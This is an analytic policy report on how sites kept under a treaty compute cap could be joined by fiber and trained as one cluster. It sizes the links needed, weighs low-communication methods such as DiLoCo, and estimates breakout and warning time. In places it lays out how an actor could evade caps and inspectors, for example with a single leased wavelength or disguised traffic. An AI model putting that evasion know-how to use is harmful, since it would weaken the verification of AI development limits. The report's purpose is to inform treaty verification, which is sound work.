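# How fast capped AI sites could be linked into one training cluster, and how much warning that would give

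## What a site cap limits and what breakout time means

A site cap is a treaty limit on the computing power that one AI facility may hold. It is one of several proposals to slow or pause the development of the most capable AI systems by controlling the hardware needed to build them. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and expensive, very few companies make them, and a building with tens of thousands of them draws enough power to be noticed. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

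O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a limit on cluster size could curb high-risk training while leaving room for smaller training jobs and for inference, the everyday running of finished models. A cap on sites is a simple version of such a limit, because inspectors can visit a building and count what is in it. But a state or company could keep every site under the cap, join several by optical fiber, and train one model across all of them. Sites that train together this way form a linked cluster, and its total computing power can be several times the cap.

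Sites can be linked because of how developers already train large models. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, in many small steps. At each step the chips run a batch of examples through the model, work out how each weight should change to reduce the error, and apply the change. To go faster, developers run several copies of the model at once, each on its own share of the batch. The copies then exchange their proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the same average, so that they stay identical. Engineers call this exchange gradient synchronization. The copies can sit in different cities as long as the connection between them carries the updates fast enough. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo can work over slower connections because the sites exchange updates only once in many steps.

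### Where existing proposals draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its central unit is the "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between separate host machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". Two sites a thousand kilometers apart that train one model together are therefore a single cluster under the draft, however slow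 the link between them, while a plain site cap has no clause that would combine them.

Both numbers are compromises. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the chip limit by accident. Those chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the size above which the draft bans training runs. 25 Gbit/s is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center but slow for AI hardware. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses. A footnote in *Article II*, a version of the same definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chip limit at twice what the book described as clearly safe.

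The clause about chips that work together proved hard to enforce. An evader could spread thousands of chips over small nodes, each below the line, and deny everything if inspectors found one node. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a sort of loophole. To address this, MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026. A set of chips now also counts as covered if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s at 80 GB each. Nvidia's older A100 also comes with 80 GB but performs only about a third as many operations per second as the H100, so the original rule would have allowed about 50 A100s in one node, while the new rule allows 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training at frontier scale and forces an evader to use five times as many nodes. That estimate comes from a simulator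 that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI announced it ahead of the full study.

Another approach would build the limit into the hardware. In a "fixed set", a concept that O'Gara and colleagues credit to Kulp and colleagues (2024), each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its small pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is very slow. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which chips check one another's cryptographic identities and connect to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator can change. Either mechanism would directly obstruct linking, but both have a known weakness. Someone who tampered successfully with a few devices could use them as a bridge to pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, and better low-communication methods would make even a slow outside connection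 more useful.

The MIRI draft allows a facility to hold far more than 16 H100-equivalents if its government declares it and inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, whereas a site cap prohibits any facility from exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues want chips in few places, partly because other states can more easily watch concentrated hardware and strike it in a crisis. A site cap spreads the same hardware over more buildings, which makes the connections between them matter more.

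Neither kind of treaty is in force, and as of late November 2026 neither looks close. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for theirs did not yet exist. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has since proposed a temporary US–China pause in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor covered in July 2026. The US and China have agreed to much less. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance. In November Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes it, according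 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has also said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Breakout and sneak-out

The term for judging a gap like this, breakout time, comes from nuclear arms control. It is the time a country would need, once it decided to stop complying, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal restricted Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to extend that to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. That year covered only producing the uranium, and building a working weapon from it would have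 taken longer.

Specialists distinguish breakout from "sneak-out". In a breakout, a state uses its declared facilities more or less openly and bets on finishing before anyone can stop it, while in a sneak-out it builds in secret and bets that nobody will notice. Limits on declared equipment lengthen a breakout but do little about a hidden plant, which intelligence services and inspectors have to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) presents a model in which covert attempts become more frequent once states judge the risk of detection to be low enough. The model's threshold is a hypothesis, so the model illustrates the logic but doesn't provide a rate that analysts could use.

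Scher and colleagues carry both ideas over to AI. They define breakout time as the time between the start of an attempt to create superintelligence and its success, and they concede that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, the draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption. (A state might also leave such an agreement lawfully; Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months.)

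Linking capped sites falls somewhere between breakout and sneak-out. The other parties would already know where the facilities are, and one with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide. But a state can conceal the purpose of the fiber between its facilities, and later what kind of traffic it carries. The linking can look like ordinary business for months before becoming an open violation.

A September 2026 proposal, published with that month's Trump–Xi summit in mind, would base an AI pause on breakout time. The parties would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build gravely dangerous systems, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or that can help someone carry out a biological attack. To reach that target, they could adjust the strength of the permitted models and the number of chips that anyone may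 accumulate. A stricter limit on one would allow a looser limit on the other.

The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years, compared with one year in the Iran deal, mainly because the timing of AI progress is uncertain. Each generation of models helps researchers build the next, so progress accelerates on the way to the threshold and the remaining time is hard to forecast. If the parties aim for three years and overestimate by a factor of three, they still have one year, which the proposal takes as the minimum for slow-moving institutions. The same error with a one-year target would leave four months. The proposal describes the one-year minimum as somewhat arbitrary. It also overstates the contrast with uranium, because most of the separation work is done by the time a stockpile reaches 20 percent enrichment, so nuclear breakout speeds up near the end too. The case for a wide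 margin still holds, but it is less clear that anyone could still achieve one. The same proposal puts fully autonomous self-improvement only one to two years away at the current pace, and for that reason it favors destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models.

### Adding up the time

For linked sites, breakout time runs from the decision to break the limit until a model trained beyond the limit exists. Two sums cover what an analyst needs:

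breakout time = link time + integration + training run − overlap

warning time = breakout time − delay before recognition

Link time is the time spent getting enough network capacity between the sites. Integration is the work of making equipment and software at several sites run as one training system. Overlap covers any stages that happen at the same time. The delay before recognition starts with the decision, as breakout time does, and ends when other parties understand what is happening.

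In an invented example, the link takes 90 days, integration 30 and the training run 60, and engineers do 20 days of the integration while crews are still working on the link. Breakout time is then 160 days. If other governments recognize the move on day 100, when joint training starts, they have 60 days of warning.

Link time counts only the work that remains on the day of the decision. A company that has spent years connecting its data centers for ordinary commercial reasons may have almost no work left. Slower construction adds warning time only if outsiders can tell what the construction is for. If a cable project looks like normal telecom work throughout, rules that lengthen it by 100 days add no warning time, because outsiders also recognize its purpose 100 days later.

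How much warning is enough depends on what governments would do with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and defines the "response window" as the time one country has to act on a secret advance by the other. In its worked example, voluntary cooperation holds only while that window is longer than about 6.9 months, and growth in computing power during the pause shrinks the window below that level after 18.9 months. The example assumes particular national payoffs and compute that doubles every six months, so the exact months are not reliable estimates. But growth in computing power can also shrink the window under site caps, because a cap on each site does not limit the number of sites, and every compliant site a country adds shortens the training run of a future linked cluster.

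### Three illustrative cases

The estimates of link time use three cases. In each, one actor owns five sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, all exactly at the cap, and wants to train a model with 10^27 operations. These figures are assumptions, chosen partly for easy arithmetic, but they are plausible. O'Gara and colleagues mention more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training frontier systems. The 10^27 operations are ten times the reporting threshold for training runs in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

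If the chips also achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, five sites together perform about 2 × 10^20 operations per second and reach the target in about 58 days. One site alone needs about 292 days. So a site cap without a separate limit on training runs still allows a model of this size, but training takes about ten months instead of the two a linked cluster would need. If the owner starts the run at one site on the day of the decision and adds the others once the fiber is ready, the link shortens the run only if it is finished within 292 days.

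The cases differ in what already lies between the sites. Long-distance connections use fiber pairs, which are two glass fibers, one for each direction, that can carry many wavelengths of light at once. A transponder at each end converts data into an optical signal and back, and on long routes powered huts called amplifier sites strengthen the signal. A customer who needs only part of a fiber pair's capacity can use a leased wavelength, which is one channel on a carrier's working fiber with a fixed data rate, such as 400 Gbit/s. Dark fiber is fiber already in the ground that carries no signal because it has no equipment connected to it. A lateral is a short cable that joins a site to the nearest main route.

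| Case | Between the sites on the day of the decision | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone case | A private fiber network in daily use | Shift capacity to training; add transponders if the existing capacity is too small |
| Spare-fiber case | Dark fiber along a nearby route | Obtain the fiber, build laterals, install transponders and amplifiers |
| New-cable case | No usable fiber on at least part of the route | Get permission for a route, lay cable, then install the same equipment |

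All three cases have the same chips, target and assumed efficiency, so they differ in how long the sites take to link and how much of the work an outsider could see.

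## How much link capacity a joint training run needs

Sites that train one model together normally exchange gradients at every step, and the kind of link they need depends on the size of that exchange. A few leased wavelengths are enough for some runs, while others would fill an entire fiber pair or even more than a hundred pairs.

### Sizing the link

The rate comes from a short formula:

link rate = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed for the exchange

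A gradient contains one number for every parameter (weight), and developers usually send each number as 16 bits. One exchange for a model with one trillion parameters is therefore 16 trillion bits (16 Tbit). The link capacity needed depends on how long a training step lasts and how much of the step the exchange may take up.

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds. If the sites can send their gradients in the background throughout the step, the link needs 1.6 Tbit/s, which four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths can carry. If the chips have to stop and wait during the exchange, the owner will want to keep it short. Limiting it to half a second, or 5 percent of the step, requires 32 Tbit/s, or 80 such wavelengths. One fiber pair with 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s is enough, since it can carry 51.2 Tbit/s.

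Ten seconds is a reasonable step length for the five-site cases. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), if the model uses all its parameters for each one. At 2 × 10^20 operations per second, the five sites process about 330 million tokens in 10 seconds. Larger batches would mean longer steps and fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra examples hardly improve each update. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion, and assumes that it grows with the square root of the training set. A run of 10^27 operations covers about 167 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives a batch of about 320 million. A step much longer than 10 seconds would therefore waste computing power.

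*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) does a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The result is 1.3 TB per step, which at 10 seconds a step is about 1.1 Tbit/s in each direction.

A smaller link still works, but it slows the run. With enough capacity, the five sites need about 58 days:

| Link rate | Time to send 16 Tbit | Training run if the sites wait | Training run if they send in the background |
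|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Tbit/s | 0.5 seconds | 61 days | 58 days |
| 6.4 Tbit/s | 2.5 seconds | 73 days | 58 days |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | 117 days | 58 days |
| 0.8 Tbit/s | 20 seconds | 175 days | 117 days |
| 0.4 Tbit/s | 40 seconds | 292 days | 234 days |

At 0.4 Tbit/s (a single 400 Gbit/s wavelength), sites that stop and wait take 292 days to finish the training run. One site training alone takes just as long, so the link would save no time. Increasing capacity from 6.4 to 32 Tbit/s saves at most 12 days, and an owner in a hurry might not want to wait for the extra equipment.

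The formula simplifies by counting one full copy of the gradient per exchange. In practice the sites would probably use a ring, in which each site sends only to its neighbors. They cut the gradient into as many parts as there are sites. Each part travels around the ring while every site adds its own numbers, and then the finished sum travels around again to reach every site. With N sites, each one sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient. For five sites that is 1.6 times, or 25.6 Tbit in the example. If the sites use both directions around the ring, each direction carries half of that, or 12.8 Tbit. The formula's one full copy, 16 Tbit, lies between these two figures. Each of the ring's five links needs enough capacity for this traffic, and the slowest link limits the speed of the whole exchange.

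The 5 percent allowance is stricter than necessary because it assumes the chips never compute and communicate at the same time. Software can start sending the gradients of a model's last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated ordinary training of a 5-billion-parameter model in two data centers, with one-second steps. Sending the gradients evenly over each step would take about 80 Gbit/s. A link of 113 Gbit/s, about 1.4 times that rate, was enough to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. The same ratio would put the trillion-parameter example at about 2.3 Tbit/s instead of 32. A simulation of a small model is weak evidence for one 200 times larger, but 32 Tbit/s is probably a high estimate.

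The formula also leaves out the time signals take to travel between sites, which is small compared with a 10-second step. It assumes the run is pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Sites can generate those attempts separately, so Epoch AI treats pretraining as the worst case for the link.

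### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI, a research organization, used the same arithmetic to design a much larger linked cluster. The design uses many sites because US utilities struggle to supply 10 GW in one place, while many gas power plants run far below their capacity. Epoch AI picked 23 plants in the eastern US with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, placed a hypothetical data center next to each, and joined the data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 50 times the target in the illustrative cases.

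The model would have 72 trillion parameters. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million updates, which leaves just under 5 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows 5 percent of that time, or 250 milliseconds, to exchange data between sites. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five extra days. At 16 bits per parameter, one exchange is about 1,150 Tbit. A link of 6 Pbit/s (6,000 Tbit/s) sends this in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Such a link needs about 120 fiber pairs, each carrying 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, and has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

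The network would cost little compared with the data centers it connects. Epoch AI puts the buried cable at $290 million and the switches at $120 million, or $410 million in total. The data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the servers in them another $150 billion. The network estimate leaves out transponders. At 800 Gbit/s per channel, carrying 6 Pbit/s takes 7,500 of them at each end of each stretch of cable, or 345,000 in all. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. That would bring the network to about $2.1 billion, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate but less than 3 percent of the cost of the data centers, even without counting the servers. Cost is therefore unlikely to delay the owner, but permits for a cable that crosses several states might, and Epoch AI expects them to be complex.

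This link's capacity is almost 190 times the 32 Tbit/s in the trillion-parameter example, mainly because the model is 72 times as large. The steps are also half as long, which doubles the required rate, and the remaining factor of 1.3 allows for the signal's travel time and some margin.

The model's size depends partly on its design. Epoch AI assumed a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, here 4 trillion of 72 trillion. This greatly reduces computation, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. In the five-site cases, a mixture of experts with one trillion active parameters and the same 18-to-one ratio of total to active parameters would need 576 Tbit/s for a 5 percent allowance, or 12 fiber pairs instead of one. An analyst who knows only how many chips the sites hold can therefore misjudge the required link capacity by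 a factor of ten or more.

### Training with fewer exchanges

All of these figures assume an exchange at every step. Low-communication methods drop that assumption. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All sites start the round with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
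3. Each site works out the difference between its new weights and the ones it started with. This difference is its "outer gradient", and it contains the combined effect of all the steps in the round.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. A second optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) applies the average to the weights from the start of the round. It also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which produces better models than plain averaging. Every site takes over the result and begins the next round.

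With 100 steps in a round, the sites in the trillion-parameter example exchange 16 Tbit every 1,000 seconds, an average of 16 Gbit/s. That is 4 percent of one 400 Gbit/s wavelength and below the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the MIRI draft, so the sites would count as one cluster only under the draft's clause about chips that work together.

Basic DiLoCo lowers the average data rate but not the peak. At the end of a round the sites still have to send the full 16 Tbit, which would keep them waiting another 1,000 seconds over a 16 Gbit/s link. Limiting the wait to 5 percent of the round would require 320 Gbit/s. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids this problem by dividing the weights into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time at different points in the round while they continue training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team used 24 fragments and rounds of 24 steps, so one fragment was due at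 every step and traffic stayed fairly even. With 100 fragments of equal size, the example would need a steady 16 Gbit/s.

Compression can lower the rate further. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team cut each number from 16 bits to 4, the loss (the standard measure of prediction error) of a model with 2 billion parameters rose by only 0.09 percent. At 2 bits, it rose by 32 percent.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got 2 bits to work by having each participant send only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096 and carry most of the remainder over to the next round. Each number sent takes 2 bits plus 12 for its position, so the block shrinks to 1/73 of its size at 16 bits per number. (The paper gives the factor as more than 146, which matches a starting point of 32 bits.) Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. With these settings, each site in the example would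 send about 0.7 Gbit/s and receive about 3 Gbit/s from the other four.

| Method, for one trillion parameters and 10-second steps | Link rate | What could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, sites wait (5 percent allowance) | 32 Tbit/s | 80 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s, or one fiber pair at 64 × 800 Gbit/s |
| Exchange at every step, in the background | 1.6 Tbit/s | 4 wavelengths |
| Exchange every 100 steps, sites wait (5 percent allowance) | 320 Gbit/s | 1 wavelength |
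| Exchange every 100 steps, in fragments in the background | 16 Gbit/s | A small part of one wavelength |
| Exchange every 30 steps, with the Covenant-72B compression | About 3 Gbit/s | A fast business internet connection |

If low-communication training works at the scale of a frontier run, then, the owner doesn't need a large link at all.

### Evidence from actual runs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the drop in traffic in July 2026, in a project supervised by a MIRI researcher. They were testing whether an inspector could tell training from inference by watching the traffic between machines. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each and a 100 Gbit/s link between them. In the ordinary run, the machines communicated at every step and sent more than 10 TB in total, at a steady 2 GB/s. In the DiLoCo run, they exchanged updates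 once every 500 steps and sent about 100 GB in total. The link was idle except for occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s.

The hundredfold drop in traffic is real, but it is hard to apply to linked sites. In the ordinary run, the machines also split the weights between them and had to exchange them at every step, so the baseline included more traffic than gradients alone would have produced. The experiment also used only four chips, which makes it weak evidence about a run on half a million, and it focused on traffic rather than the quality of the trained models.

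Sarbakysh and Moskvin still detected the DiLoCo run easily. They had set their alarm at 1 MB/s, and text generation on the same cluster averaged only about 10 kB/s between the machines. At the edge of a large site, text generation no longer produces so much less traffic than training. They estimate that inference generates up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, at two bytes per token. At that rate, 100,000 chips serving text would send about 16 Gbit/s to customers, the same as the average for the low-communication example. An inspector would therefore have to look at where the traffic goes as well as how much there is.

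Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training ran more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization, though the team concedes that the comparison is a little artificial, since anyone planning an ordinary run would arrange more bandwidth beforehand. The connection speeds are more useful for estimating capacity. If the required rate grows in proportion to the model, one trillion parameters would need 170 to 420 Gbit/s with the same settings, or about the capacity of one optical wavelength.

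Google's version also copes better with interruptions, which matters for a linked cluster because links between distant sites are less dependable than cables inside a building. In basic DiLoCo, a failed exchange is a serious problem because the exchange brings the copies back into agreement. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that ignoring such failures risks making the training unstable. In Google's system, a central program merges the updates from whichever groups of chips report in time, and a group that drops out catches up later.

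The models lost little quality in Google's controlled comparisons. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. With eight separate groups of chips, models of 5 and 9 billion parameters scored slightly higher than ordinarily trained models on text but lower on image tasks, by 2.1 points at 5 billion parameters and 0.9 at 9 billion.

Other results are less favorable. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that most studies of DiLoCo compare how well models predict text, and few test how well they do tasks after fine-tuning. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, their own version did worse than ordinary training. When the team ran its own test of tasks after fine-tuning, its model scored 35.4 against 23.8 on school mathematics, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a test of professional and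 academic knowledge.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026. Participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached 10 billion parameters. Consilience, another internet run, has 40 billion parameters but uses a different method from DiLoCo, sending compressed updates at every step.

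Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, Llama 2 70B and K2. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Llama 2's 65.6 and K2's 65.5. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, below their 84.3 and 82.9. They acknowledge that the three models differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores don't show how much infrequent exchanges hurt performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a 2026 model with better data ought to beat it on some tests anyway.

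The bigger gap is in scale, because Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the run in the illustrative cases. Companies may have gone further without publishing their methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, as Google did Gemini 1.5. Neither company has said how far apart its data centers were.

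Having only five large sites helps their owner, because copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging many of them wastes more of what each has learned than averaging a few. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team saw no loss of quality with two to eight groups of chips and a slight loss with 16. In Rahman's model of training efficiency, infrequent exchanges typically waste 2 to 10 percent of the computing power, and the large losses come from having a great many copies. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. Applying it to five copies of a trillion-parameter model therefore means extrapolating far beyond the model sizes tested, though not the number of copies. The extrapolation is plausible because larger models have so far suffered less from the drift.

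### The dispute over compute governance

Rahman, who works at MIRI, thinks low-communication training leaves a serious gap in compute governance, which regulates AI through the hardware it needs. In Rahman's simulations, a developer who kept every node below the registration line could still exceed every existing or proposed limit on training runs, though at a much higher cost. Limits on bandwidth would not help much, because fast connections are easy to get and developers can disguise the traffic. Rahman thinks chip registries, limits on memory as well as computing power, whistleblower programs and inspections could together restore oversight.

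Kryś and colleagues worry about developers who divide a run among several cloud companies, so that each company sees only a modest job. They note that low-communication methods often cut synchronization by a factor of up to 500, which makes such splitting much easier. Scher and Thiergart had already concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that exempting medium-sized sites from monitoring is risky if several can act as one, and that governments should track the chips themselves instead of relying on finding data centers.

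Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider fears about decentralized training overstated. According to the article, only about a dozen companies own enough hardware for frontier training, even counting all their sites, so the list of companies to watch is short. Governments can follow their chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing power. Anyone who linked many smaller data centers would also need large amounts of fiber, and the construction would be easy to spot.

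Low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs, as Kryś and colleagues stress, and any loss of efficiency increases it. They therefore expect export controls on chips to stay useful. A chip registry or a limit on a country's total stock of chips would also remain mostly effective.

The Transformer article's argument about fiber is weaker now than when it was published. It applies to ordinary synchronization between sites with no cable nearby, but a low-communication run might fit on one leased wavelength and need no construction. The article cites a 10-billion-parameter model as the state of the art for DiLoCo, so it predates both Covenant-72B and Google's tests across four regions. It also raises a point that could weaken its own case: reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges than pretraining, so a shift toward it would reduce the need for both large facilities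 and large fiber projects. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautions in the article that researchers do not yet understand this kind of training well.

Knowing who owns the chips also matters less under a site cap than under other rules. The other parties need to find out whether the five sites are training together, and they can't determine that from ownership records.

Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into fixed sets of, for example, 128, and tightly limiting each set's outside bandwidth. This would also make low-communication training harder, but it would prevent training within a site, which a site cap permits. Inspectors would have to apply the limit at the edge of the site instead, and leave room for customer traffic that may be as large as the training traffic they want to block.

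The remaining disagreement is mostly about scale. If low-communication methods fail somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, the owner will need several Tbit/s, and Heim and Pilz are right that fiber is a bottleneck for anyone who doesn't already have it. If the methods keep working, one wavelength or less will be enough. No published run comes close to settling this, so a cautious estimate of how long linking the sites would take should allow for the possibility that the smaller link is enough.

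## Links already in service and leased wavelengths

To estimate link time, an analyst should first find out what already connects the sites. If one company owns them all, it has probably joined them with its own fiber, and the link may need no work. Otherwise the quickest option is usually to lease wavelengths from a carrier, which can take from a day to several months.

### Companies that already train across sites

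Google has trained models in more than one data center since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes how the company trained the largest one, Gemini Ultra, in several data centers. Google grouped its own AI chips, called TPUs, into sets of 4,096 and split the model among the chips in each set. The sets exchanged gradients over Google's own network, which was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, so Google didn't need a low-communication method.

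Google again trained synchronously across several data centers for Gemini 2.5, using groups of 8,960 newer chips. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, although hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. About half of the lost time went to reconfiguring the run around failed chips, and the other half to rare cases where automatic recovery didn't work. The paper does not list slow links between data centers as a cause. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 percent on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller scale.

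These reports give neither the number of groups nor the distance between the data centers, some of which could be neighboring buildings. One group of the newer chips is equivalent to about 4,150 H100s, so each site in the illustrative cases is equivalent to about 24 groups. Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, quotes the head of Google Cloud as saying that the first Gemini was trained across multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, claim that Google can now connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, but they are describing a product and report no training run of that size.

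OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough computing power available, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian. A site cap would create much the same need. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes him as saying that the team had to change its software to use several clusters, and that the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with. A paper on power use that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI mentions training jobs that span data centers "in the same grid". Those data centers could still be far apart, since a single American power grid covers most of the eastern half of the country.

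Microsoft has built a dedicated wide-area network, the "AI WAN", for this kind of work. It connects the company's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, to each other and to its older AI supercomputers. Microsoft designed each Fairwater site for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than H100s, so a full site would exceed the cap in the illustrative cases. Microsoft would then have to spread its chips over more locations, which its existing network could connect.

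Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 miles of new fiber in one year. According to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the AI network combines new cable with fiber that Microsoft acquired years ago and repurposed. Neither gives a build time for the route between the two sites.

Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles amount to far fewer miles of cable, because the industry counts every strand in a cable separately. IEEE ComSoc's *Zayo announces “Waves on Demand,” security enhancements, and network growth* reports that Zayo, an American carrier, planned in 2023 to build 2,951 miles of long-distance cable containing 708,000 fiber miles, or 240 strands per cable. At that density, 120,000 fiber miles would fit in 500 miles of cable. But linking two sites takes only a few strands. One fiber pair over 700 miles uses 1,400 fiber miles, about 1 percent of what Microsoft added, and can carry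 more than the highest rate in the trillion-parameter example.

Microsoft has shown less about joint training than about the network. It announced the two-site system in November 2025, describing much of it in the future tense. The first Wisconsin data center was finished only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, describes the site as running and connected to the one in Georgia. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, partly written with AI tools, claims that pretraining typically stays at one site while reinforcement learning and data generation move to others. If so, the two sites may work together every day without ever exchanging gradients at every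 step, though they would still be able to.

### China's national networks

A state may also have its own network. In December 2025, China switched on the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), also called the Future Network Test Facility, which has about 55,000 km of optical lines and reaches 40 cities. Gizmodo (2025), citing the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that CENI lets distant computing centers operate as one system across about 2,000 km. Aliyeva (2025) gives an efficiency of about 98 percent in *China unveils largest AI supercomputer*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing which model the engineers trained, how many chips they used and what method they followed.

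In its public demonstration, CENI transferred 72 TB of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou province to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily. Tom's Hardware puts the distance at 1,000 km. The transfer rate works out at 100 Gbit/s, a quarter of one 400 Gbit/s wavelength. At that rate, one 16 Tbit gradient exchange would take 160 seconds instead of the 10 seconds available. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, cites a speed 10,400 times that of an ordinary internet connection, which would have needed 699 days for the transfer. That comparison assumes an internet connection of less than 10 Mbit/s, which is slow even for a home connection.

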